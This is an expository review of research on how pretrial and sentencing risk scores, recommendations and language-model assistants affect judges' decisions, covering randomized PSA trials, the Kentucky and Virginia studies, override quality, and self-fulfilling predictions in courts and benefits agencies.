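Another approach treats agreement among decision-makers as evidence. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the developer records those defendants as people who would have failed if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* favors this approach because some defendants have no chance of release, for example when the law makes them ineligible for bail, so data on released people cannot cover them. But judges can agree and still be wrong, and if they share a prejudice, the developer will record it as a fact about the defendants.

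**Differences in leniency** require less trust in the judges' decisions, but they are useful only if strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig checked this by testing whether defendants' characteristics predicted the leniency of the judge they got. The method provides direct evidence about defendants whom some judges would release and others would jail, but not about those whom every judge would jail, so researchers who want a single estimate for the whole population have to extrapolate.

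Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the assignment of judges in New York to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants, including those in jail. They concluded that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups came from the release decisions, not from differences in risk.

How wrong such an estimate can be depends on how far it extrapolates. In the invented example, police rearrest 20% of the defendants released by the strict judge and 25% of those released by the lenient one. A straight line through these rates reaches 30% when everyone is released, or 30 rearrests. A line through the numbers of rearrests, 12 and 20, gives 28. Both estimates are too low because the last 20 defendants are riskier than either trend suggests. With many judges, including some who release almost everyone, the extrapolation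 would be shorter. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains when differences between decision-makers are enough for an exact answer and when they only narrow the range of possible answers.

**Bounds** give that range without choosing a single estimate within it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops ways to do this for a model's predictions and its measured performance. A range can be enough to settle a question. For example, Rambachan could show that certain judges were making mistakes even though the exact risk of the people they jailed was unknown. A range can also be too wide to be useful. Researchers can narrow it by assuming more, but in the table, assuming that jailed defendants are at most twice as risky gives a range of 20 to 28, which excludes the true value. A range based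 on the records of lenient judges deserves more trust than one based on what a researcher considers reasonable.

**Randomized trials** are another way around the problem. A court could discover everybody's outcome by releasing people at random, but no court is likely to. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much researchers can learn by randomizing only whether the judge sees a score.

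Suppose 200 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 100, and a judge sees a score only for the second group. She releases 60 defendants in the first group, and police rearrest 12 of them but not the other 48. She releases 70 in the second group, and police rearrest 15 of them but not the other 55. Let *N* be the number in each group who would avoid rearrest if released. Because the assignment is random, *N* should be the same for both groups, apart from chance. The judge needlessly jails *N* − 48 people without the score and *N* − 55 with it. Whatever *N* is, the score prevents seven needless detentions but leads to three more rearrests, a net reduction of four errors.

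The trial does not reveal *N*, so it can show how the score changes the judge's error rate but not how often she is wrong. It also cannot give an exact error rate for the score acting alone, because some people whom the score would release are in jail in both groups. It can only put bounds on that rate. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' Wisconsin trial, the bounds were tight enough to show that the PSA's recommendations alone would do worse than the judge, whose own error rate barely changed when she saw them.

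The comparison is valid only if the score affects the outcome solely through the judge's decision. It would not be valid if, for example, she told a defendant that he scored badly and he then took more care to attend court. The trial still measures her decisions against a chosen outcome, so if she knowingly takes the risk of releasing the single parent and the parent misses court, her decision counts as an error.

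## How much a score changes the decision

A score's *influence* is the difference between the decisions people make with it and the decisions they make in comparable cases without it. In the trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge didn't see the PSA and 75.5% of cases where the judge did. The PSA's influence was therefore 5.6 percentage points, give or take about four. Agreement alone is poor evidence that a tool affected a judge's decisions, because the judge often agreed with the PSA without seeing it. That is not very surprising, since both used the same criminal record.

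The figure of 5.6 in every 100 decisions is a net change. If the judge sometimes moved away from a recommendation after reading it, those cases offset some of the moves toward it, and the PSA changed more decisions than that.

### Two trials of the PSA

The Dane County trial covered 1,891 first hearings, at which the judge chose between a signature bond (a promise to return) and cash bail. Imai and colleagues' Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests, and the judges worked from the file alone. In both trials, the researchers withheld the PSA at random in about half the cases. They still knew what it would have recommended, so they could compare defendants with the same recommendation whose judges did and did not see it.

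| Share of defendants who got cash bail | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, signature bond recommended | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, cash bail recommended | 43% | 52% |
| Dane County, everyone | 25% | 26% |
| Utah, release recommended | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, release not recommended | 85% | 84% |
| Utah, everyone | 82% | 76% |

Imai and colleagues report the Utah results as shares of all cases, so the rates have to be calculated. In the half without the PSA, 13.3% of defendants had a release recommendation and were released without cash bail, and another 52.7% had a release recommendation but got cash bail. So 66.0% had a release recommendation, and judges set cash bail for 80% of them (52.7/66.0). In the half with the PSA, they set it for 72% of defendants with a release recommendation (46.1/64.1).

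An eight-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because each half had more than 3,000 such defendants. Still, the judges departed from the advice in nearly three-quarters of the cases where they had it.

The same data allow a rough check on whether the extra leniency led to more arrests. Among defendants with a release recommendation, about 13% had a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge had not seen the PSA, and about 14% when the judge had. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Because some defendants pay cash bail, these figures do not show how many more people went home.

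The PSA moved decisions in opposite directions in the two places. Dane County's judge was more lenient than the local framework, and seeing the PSA mainly led to more cash bail for people with a cash bail recommendation. Utah's judges were much stricter than their framework and moved toward release. In Dane County, a shift toward less cash bail in other cases offset the increase, so anyone who looked only at the overall bail rate would conclude that the judge had ignored the tool. The judge's error rate barely changed, so the changed decisions were probably worse about as often as they were better.

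One objection to both trials is that a judge who sees a score in half of all cases may not behave like a judge who always sees it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part in Dane County and saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. Because people like to decide consistently, a judge in that position may ignore the score altogether, or may pick up its pattern and apply it to the odd-numbered cases too. Either habit would make the measured influence smaller than that of a permanent rollout.

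Raji and Liu model two other habits. A judge with limited capacity to act on high-risk ratings may respond less to each one as they pile up, and a judge who sees the tool make mistakes may stop trusting it. If so, a trial's result applies only to the threshold and model it tested. This argument rests on a model and simulations using the Dane County data, so it is a reason for caution about the 5.6 points but doesn't provide a better number. The studies of Kentucky and Virginia below avoid the problem because the tool was in place for every eligible case, but they lack random assignment.

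### Information, automation bias and cover

A score may change a judge's decision by giving her *new information*. If she had missed or underrated a pending charge, for example, the score may change her estimate of the risk. She may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, perhaps because she has thirty more files to get through. Or the recommendation may give her *cover*. Her estimate of the risk stays the same, but she expects less blame if the defendant commits a crime because she can point to the recommendation.

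A county that is thinking of buying a tool should consider why a score would change its judges' decisions. If judges use the score as information, a more accurate model should produce better decisions. If they accept the model's output unchecked, they will repeat its mistakes. If they want protection from blame, accuracy matters less than where the threshold is set, because the threshold determines whom they can release without taking all the blame.

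Albright sets out the cover explanation as a comparison of two costs to the judge. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* what detaining somebody costs the judge. The judge requires money when:

*p* × *B* > *q* × *D*

Suppose *p* is 20%, *B* is 10, *q* is 50% and *D* is 3. The judge's expected loss is 2 if she releases the defendant and 1.5 if she requires money bail, so she requires money bail. Then the legislature recommends release for this kind of defendant, and *B*, the blame for a bad outcome, falls from 10 to 7. Her expected loss from release is now 1.4, so she releases the defendant, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

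Albright assumes that the public will see the strict decision as correct, so the formula includes no blame for a crime that follows money bail. But someone who is lenient against a recommendation risks more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright's example is a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed. Critics objected in part that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

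### Kentucky: the same score with a recommendation added

In most places, judges receive the score and the recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one they respond to. Kentucky is the exception, because its judges already had the score when a 2011 law added a recommendation of release without money bail. If recommendations affect judges only by telling them the risk, the law should not have changed their decisions.

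Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, excluding offenses for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about 50%. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Release without money bail hardly changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

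Another comparison looks only at people just on either side of the line. Defendants with 13 points and those with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but only those with 13 had a recommendation. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money. The gap exists partly because staff told the judge "moderate" for 13 points and "high" for 14, and because people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation, on a base of 16%.

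The law also required court staff to tell judges the risk level on the phone, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The jump at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges reacted to the label the same way before and after the law, they must already have been hearing it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation alone, an increase of 30 to 40%.

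The most persuasive evidence against the information explanation comes from the easiest cases. About 7% of defendants faced only a misdemeanor and had no risk factors. A judge would see this within seconds of picking up the phone, so hearing "low risk" would have added no information. Yet these defendants' rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Blind acceptance does not fit the Kentucky data well either. After the law took effect, judges still required money from or detained more than half of the people recommended for release. Albright concludes that the results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as cover from blame, and adds that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. But bail records don't show whether judges feared blame. A judge who had no such fear, but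 believed that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, would have changed her decisions in the same way. Albright's evidence that the recommendation had its own effect is much stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of that effect.

An earlier study of the same law, Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found a much smaller change. Stevenson calculated that the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by 4. The results probably differ partly because Albright counts decisions to require no money, while Stevenson counts people who got out of jail, many of whom would have found the money anyway. Both results can be true, and Stevenson's matters more to a defendant.

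Albright also describes a study by David Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that decides whether to detain people who face deportation. After ICE's tool stopped producing recommendations to release, the release rate fell by 50%. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the effect of losing the recommendation from the effect of the new scores.

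The other study, by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), used arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines, an older kind of recommendation. When someone added up the guidelines worksheet wrongly, the sentence moved in the direction of the mistake. An adding mistake contains no information about the offender, so it could have affected the sentence only because judges wrongly trusted the total or because it gave them cover. This is about the clearest legal evidence of people following wrong advice, although the advice came from a worksheet and not a predictive model.

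### Virginia: large effects at the cutoff and none overall

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk assessments to its sentencing guidelines. Nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for *diversion*, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison, but judges could ignore the recommendation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019 working paper; final version 2024) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. As in Kentucky, people this close to the cutoff have nearly the same score, so the difference measures the effect of the recommendation. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion got it.

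Stevenson and Doleac then measured the tool's effect on sentencing as a whole by comparing defendants who were eligible for it with defendants who were not, before and after the state adopted it. For nonviolent offenders, they found a precisely estimated net effect close to zero on both the chance of incarceration and the length of sentences. Judges had moved jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the scores had improved the judges' predictions, this shift should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less as the years went by.

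One reason is that the judges' goal differed from the one the tool was designed for. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants score badly, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If the judges had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, and their sentences would have become 53% longer. The actual changes were 4 points and 12%. Mercy toward the young is another omitted payoff, and Stevenson and Doleac think it may have led earlier research, including research on bail, to overstate how badly judges predict.

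Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel the benefit of locking them up. They found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. A third possibility is that the predictions were too weak to help much. Even a model that Stevenson and Doleac built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

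Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the guideline range, and only for people with high scores. Sentences just above the cutoff were 34% longer than those just below it, as the state intended. But sentences for sex offenders as a group fell after the tool arrived. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose case featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. Judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing somebody who reoffends than for jailing somebody who would not have. The hypothesis is still a conjecture. But the drop is hard to explain by the information the tool gave judges, because the tool only ranked offenders and did not estimate how likely anybody was to reoffend.

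Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* gives a more favorable account of Virginia. It describes Yi-Jen Ho's study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, which found that a diversion recommendation made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These results roughly agree with the jump at the cutoff.

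Ho's claim that following the advice also reduces reoffending is harder to accept. It relies on about 14% of people reoffending when the judge followed a diversion recommendation, compared with about 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. But the judges may have incarcerated people who seemed dangerous for reasons the score didn't include, and who would have reoffended more whatever the sentence.

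In both Virginia studies, some of the racial disparity comes from judges overriding the tool, so an audit of the scores alone would miss it. Ho found that judges rejected diversion recommendations disproportionately often for Black defendants, who served about a month longer than similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found that racial disparities did not change statewide but grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores.

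### Whether the effects are modest

After reviewing this literature, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessments have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing, and that there is no sign that judges rely on them too much. They cite frequent overrides, declining use in Virginia and the null result in Dane County. Laboratory results are similar. In one study, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone.

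The wider literature suggests a larger effect than the word "modest" implies. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after the adoption of a tool. That would reduce an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the strength of its evidence as low.

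The effect on total incarceration and crime can fairly be called "modest", at least in Virginia and Dane County, but a recommendation can have a much larger effect on a person near a cutoff. In Kentucky, the recommendation alone raised such people's chance of release without money bail by 30 to 40%. In Utah, it spared about one in ten of the defendants who would otherwise have faced cash bail against the framework's advice. The Utah result is newer than the single trial on which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place most weight. If a policy helps some defendants and harms others by similar amounts, the totals will show little or no change.

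The places with larger effects also had a different kind of recommendation. Kentucky's came from a statute, and a judge who disagreed had to give a reason. Dane County's was part of a report that one judge received in half the cases. Whether judges follow a recommendation probably depends a good deal on who backs it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's view of automation bias is better supported. A judge who sets cash bail in 72% of cases with a release recommendation is plainly not deferring to the recommendation. Unchecked acceptance can still happen in a minority of cases, as the guideline mistakes show, but nobody has found it to be a general habit among judges with risk scores.

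### Which overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges are right to override so often, using data from a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges had used a pretrial risk assessment for many years. To separate a judge's skill from her leniency, it compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or get arrested. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to only 14 such failures, her overrides caused two extra failures, and if it would have led to 18, they prevented two.

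The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolated the missing outcomes from the records of more lenient judges. The results held up under several extrapolation methods.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that there were only 62 judges, so that group is about six people, and it is uncertain what distinguishes them.

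The successful judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm did not have. They did not override it more often than the other judges, or for a visibly different kind of defendant. The other judges gave too much weight to facts like an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after a different defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

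This appears to conflict with the Dane County result, where the PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, but part of the explanation may be that the comparisons are different. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only how well judge and algorithm rank defendants. The Dane County comparison used the recommendations as the local framework issued them, and that framework called for cash bail much more often than the judge did. Even when an algorithm ranks defendants well, a harsh threshold produces many false positives. The one judge in the Dane County comparison may also have been good at the job.

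No single rule about overrides suits every judge, because forbidding them would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching the majority what the best judges pay attention to. That seems more practical than ranking judges publicly by skill, though nobody has yet tested whether it works.

### Advice from language models

General-purpose AI models can now advise a judge on the whole case, but the evidence on how judges respond is still early. The largest experiment, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

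Judges with the specific training used the tool about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts with more specifically trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and writing quality did not decline.

The study's main measures are how many cases courts finish, how often parties appeal and how rulings read, none of which shows whether JudgeGPT changed who won. A steady appeal rate is weak evidence on that point, since a court could begin to favor different parties while the same share of losers appealed.

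In the chat logs, judges mostly asked for legal research and help with drafting, and the specific training moved them toward narrower tasks such as improving a text. But roughly a fifth of the prompts involved what Mehmood and colleagues call substantial delegation, such as asking the tool for the best decision or asking it to write an opinion with little input from the judge, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a news report on the experiment. Training lowered that share. There is much more reason to worry about automation bias here than with a pretrial score, because a judge can check the PSA's nine inputs against the file fairly quickly, but checking a page of legal reasoning may take as long as writing it.

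Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model in place of the Dane County judge, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. That result is from 2024, and current models might do better, although they would have the same limited case file to work from.

Sometimes a score has little or no influence because people rarely use the software. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders a tool that predicted their clients' sentences. The defenders had said they were keen to have it, but they used it too little for the researchers to measure any effect on sentencing.

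The opposite problem arises when a judge receives advice without knowing that it came from an AI. In a survey of US federal judges, described in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 39.8% said their staff used AI for legal research, about ten percentage points more than said they used it themselves. Several did not know whether or how their staff used it. One judge had asked a clerk for a memo, and after finishing it, the clerk had asked an AI model to write one on the same question out of curiosity. If the clerk had used the model first, the judge might have mistaken its analysis of the case for the clerk's own.

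## When the decision changes the predicted outcome

If a judge sets cash bail because of a risk score, the bail can affect whether police arrest the defendant again. The score leaves out this effect because it predicts what would happen if nobody intervened, but the judge needs to compare what would happen under each of her options.

For some decisions a forecast is enough. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a weather forecast because everybody knows that umbrellas keep people dry. The effect of cash bail is much less certain. Defendants who pay have a reason to come back, because the court returns most of the money to people who comply, but those who cannot pay stay in jail. In the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 46.9% of felony defendants with money bail stayed in jail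 until their cases ended (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*).

### Four kinds of defendant

Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by whether police would rearrest them after release and whether police would rearrest them after cash bail. The table shows these groups in two invented sets of 100 defendants.

| Group | Rearrest if released | Rearrest under cash bail | First set | Second set |
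|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 55 | 55 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 20 | 5 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 20 | 35 |
| **Total rearrests if released** | | | **40** | **40** |
| **Total rearrests under cash bail** | | | **25** | **40** |

If the judge releases everybody, police rearrest the 40 preventable and hopeless defendants in each set. An accurate risk score therefore gives all 200 people the same 40%. If she sets cash bail for everybody, police rearrest the backlash and hopeless defendants, who number 25 in the first set and 40 in the second. Cash bail therefore reduces rearrests by 15 in the first set and by none in the second, where it only takes people's money or keeps them in jail. In the first set, it helps 20 people, harms 5 and makes no difference to whether police rearrest the other 75.

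Nobody can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to, because the judge makes only one decision about him. An experiment would not reveal the sizes of the groups either. If a court assigned bail at random in the first set, it would learn that the rearrest rates were 40% and 25%. But 60 safe, 15 preventable, 0 backlash and 25 hopeless defendants would produce the same rates as 35 safe, 40 preventable, 25 backlash and 0 hopeless defendants.

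"Hopeless" is too strong a word because it refers only to the two options compared. Someone who would get into trouble under either release or bail might do better with drug treatment or housing. Raji and colleagues argue that if an intervention does little for the people at highest risk, the organization may need a different one.

### What time in jail does to a case

There is good evidence that jail before trial changes what happens to people afterwards, so cash bail could plausibly cause a rearrest. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones is not enough to show this effect, because judges tend to jail people who face stronger evidence. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) avoided this problem by comparing more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who were randomly assigned to strict or lenient bail judges, as the New York studies did. According to the American Economic Association's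 *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), release cut the chance of a guilty finding by 14 percentage points, mainly because it cut the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 points. As in New York, the estimates apply only to defendants about whom judges would disagree.

Pleading guilty can be the quickest way out of jail, and defendants who hold out may wait a long time. Dobbie and Yang report that in the two cities, over 40% of detained defendants ended up with no conviction, and nearly 70% served no time beyond their pretrial detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a New Mexico court where 43% of the people whom judges ordered detained later had their cases dismissed or never prosecuted. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 37% of the cases with a detention order, after the person had spent a median of 120 days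 in jail.

Another Philadelphia study, *Distortion of Justice* (2016), attributes almost all of pretrial detention's effect on convictions to a 5.3-percentage-point rise in guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have been acquitted, entered a diversion program or had their charges dropped. *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes* (2024) found much larger effects in New York City, where any period of detention raised the chance of a guilty plea by 23 percentage points, of a conviction by 24 and of a jail or prison sentence by 35.

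The cities may really differ, but the method could also account for some of the gap. It assumes that a judge who is stricter than her colleagues about one kind of defendant is stricter about every kind. If she is harsh on drug charges and lenient on theft, the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

A meta-analysis by St. Louis (2023) combined 143 results from 57 studies. According to a Council on Criminal Justice (2023) summary, it found that detention raised the odds of conviction by 102%, of a guilty plea by 104% and of a sentence of incarceration by 236%. These increases in odds sound larger to most readers than the changes in probability they represent. If half of released defendants are convicted, a 102% increase in the odds means that about 67% of similar detained defendants are. The studies all controlled for the charge and criminal record, but these don't capture the strength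 of the evidence, so the average may be too high. Studies that rely on randomly assigned judges are better evidence, and they find effects in the same direction.

The measured effect of pretrial detention on crime depends on how long researchers count arrests. The University of New Mexico's *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release* quotes estimates from Dobbie, Goldin and Yang that release raises the chance of rearrest before the case ends by 13.4 percentage points and lowers it afterwards by 15.0 points. The two effects roughly cancel out. But a pretrial risk assessment counts only arrests before the case ends, so detention appears to reduce crime. A county that evaluated its bail policy this way would miss the later arrests that detention caused.

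Lost work may be one reason for those later arrests. Detention made people nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. Dobbie and Yang estimate the average loss at $29,000 over a working life after three days in jail, though they warn that the estimates are noisy. A criminal record may be another reason. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, a study of about two decades of felony cases in Virginia, found that a conviction without incarceration led to a long-lasting rise in reoffending. Together with the findings on guilty pleas, this suggests that jailing people before trial can increase later crime by leading them to plead guilty and get a criminal record.

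The same study found that incarceration reduced reoffending only briefly. Stevenson and Doleac, also using Virginia data, found a reduction that lasted up to seven years, so how long the effect lasts is unsettled.

Jail also affects attendance at court. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *The Benefits of Early Release from Pretrial Detention*, DeMichele compared people who spent at least seven days in jail with similar people who spent less than one. The longer stay was associated with a 39% higher chance of rearrest and a 31% higher chance of a missed hearing. He used statistical matching, which is weaker evidence than a comparison based on randomly assigned judges. In Philadelphia, defendants who spent more than three days in jail missed court in about 12% of cases, compared with 18% for those released at the start. But the jailed group includes people held until their cases ended,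 who could not miss a hearing. Holding people for a week and then releasing them may be worst for attendance.

### Accuracy after the decision

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it helps cause the outcome it predicts and *self-defeating* if it helps prevent that outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of a self-defeating prediction. A model predicts that a patient will soon be back in the hospital, so staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well.

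In bail decisions, a high risk score is self-fulfilling if it leads the judge to set bail for a "backlash" defendant, whom police rearrest only because she set bail. It is self-defeating if it leads her to set bail for a "preventable" defendant, who would have been rearrested without it. Court records don't show which defendants belong to these groups. If police rearrest a defendant after bail, he may have been "hopeless", meaning they would have rearrested him either way, and the score was right. Or he may have been a backlash defendant, and the score helped cause the arrest. A defendant with no rearrest may have been preventable, or may have been safe even without bail.

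Doctors face an extreme version of this problem. If they predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support because of it, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, stress that this damages medical knowledge, because a mistaken prediction looks the same as a correct one. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore uses a broader definition of self-fulfilling prophecy that includes patients who would have died anyway. For these patients, the prediction changed only how death came about, but it still removed the chance to check whether it was right.

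Measuring a model's accuracy again once people are using it, the usual response to doubts about a model, can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital uses a model to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who are predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors are predicted to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond to it better. They then die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients and makes the model seem to work better.

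The same thing can happen in court. Suppose a county gives 100 defendants a high score for risk of missing court and 100 a low score. Suppose also that everyone given cash bail spends a week in jail, and that this makes them about 30% more likely to miss court after release, as the 31% figure for missed hearings suggests it might.

| Policy | Missed court, high score | Missed court, low score | AUC |
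|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Cash bail for high scores only | 52 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Court reminders for high scores only | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Cash bail for everyone | 52 of 100 | 13 of 100 | 0.72 |

When a tool gives only high or low scores, its AUC is the average of the share of people who missed court who had a high score and the share of people who attended who had a low score. If a county releases everyone, these shares are 80% (40 of 50) and 60% (90 of 150), so the AUC is 0.70. Compared with releasing everyone, setting bail for high scorers causes 12 more people to miss court and raises the AUC to 0.75, while sending them reminders causes 20 fewer people to miss court and lowers it to 0.60. An official who looked only at the AUC would choose bail over reminders.

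A rise in AUC can also accompany better outcomes. If the county had previously set bail for everyone, limiting it to high scorers would mean three fewer people missed a hearing, and the AUC would rise from 0.72 to 0.75. Interpreting the AUC requires knowing what the county did before and whether its decisions help.

Calibration has a similar problem. The score gave high scorers a 40% chance of missing court, which would look too low after the bail policy and too high after the reminders. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after people start using it, either decisions did not change or the changes did not affect the outcome. Their proof assumes that everyone got the same treatment before the model was introduced, which is not true of courts, so a county could not apply the result directly. But it still undermines the common assumption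 that a score that stays accurate is a sign of success.

Old data can cause the same problem before a tool is in use. If a court began sending reminders last year, a score based on earlier cases will overstate the risk that people miss court today. Raji and colleagues call these estimates "zombie predictions." Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best way to test a tool is to give it to a random selection of decision-makers and compare what happens to people. The bail trials in Dane County and Utah did something similar by randomizing which cases came with a score.

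### A stopped payment

In benefits cases, a wrong decision can create the evidence that seems to justify it. Suppose an agency scores claimants for the risk that they will not cooperate with a review. It flags 100 people, stops their payments and asks them to attend an interview. It also asks another 100 people, whose payments continue. The score does not predict cooperation, and 10 people in each group would have missed the interview if all the payments had continued. But 15 more of the flagged people miss it because they can no longer afford the bus fare or a working phone.

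The agency has now recorded 25 missed interviews among flagged claimants and 10 among the others. The worthless score has an AUC of 0.63, just below the range that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for pretrial tools. An official would probably conclude that the flags identified uncooperative people and that the agency was right to stop their payments.

Debt can arise in the same way. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges applicants with high risk scores more interest, which makes the loan harder to repay and can cause the predicted default. A claimant whose payment stops may fall behind on rent or borrow to cover it. If the payment was stopped by mistake and the agency's model treats debt as a sign of risk, the new debt will raise the claimant's score and make the mistake look more justified each month. Restoring the payment with arrears may not repair the damage if the landlord has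 already gone to court.

An agency can check for this much more easily than a bail court can. It could keep paying a random half of the flagged claimants during the review and compare how many in each group attend their interviews. In the example, about 5 of the 50 claimants who were still paid would miss their interviews, compared with about 12 or 13 of the 50 who were not.

### Triage scores

Imai and colleagues propose that courts use *triage scores*, which estimate how likely a person with a given file is to belong to each of the four groups. They work out how to evaluate decisions on this basis and try the method on their Utah data, but they have not built triage scores for any court.

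Because the sizes of the groups can't be known, the method restricts how it assigns a loss to each decision. The total must be the sum of one loss for what happens under that decision and a separate loss for what would have happened under the other, with nothing added for a particular combination of the two. The method then needs only the rearrest rate under each option, such as the 40% and 25% in the first set of defendants.

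The table applies four versions of the costs to the two sets. A rearrest after release costs 1, and cash bail itself costs 0.1.

| What counts as a cost | First set: release | First set: bail | Second set: release | Second set: bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail itself, and rearrests after release only | 0.40 | **0.10** | 0.40 | **0.10** |
| The same, plus rearrests after bail | 0.40 | **0.35** | **0.40** | 0.50 |
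| The same, plus regret over needless bail | **0.40** | 0.41 | **0.40** | 0.56 |
| The same, plus regret over release | 0.475 | **0.41** | **0.46** | 0.56 |

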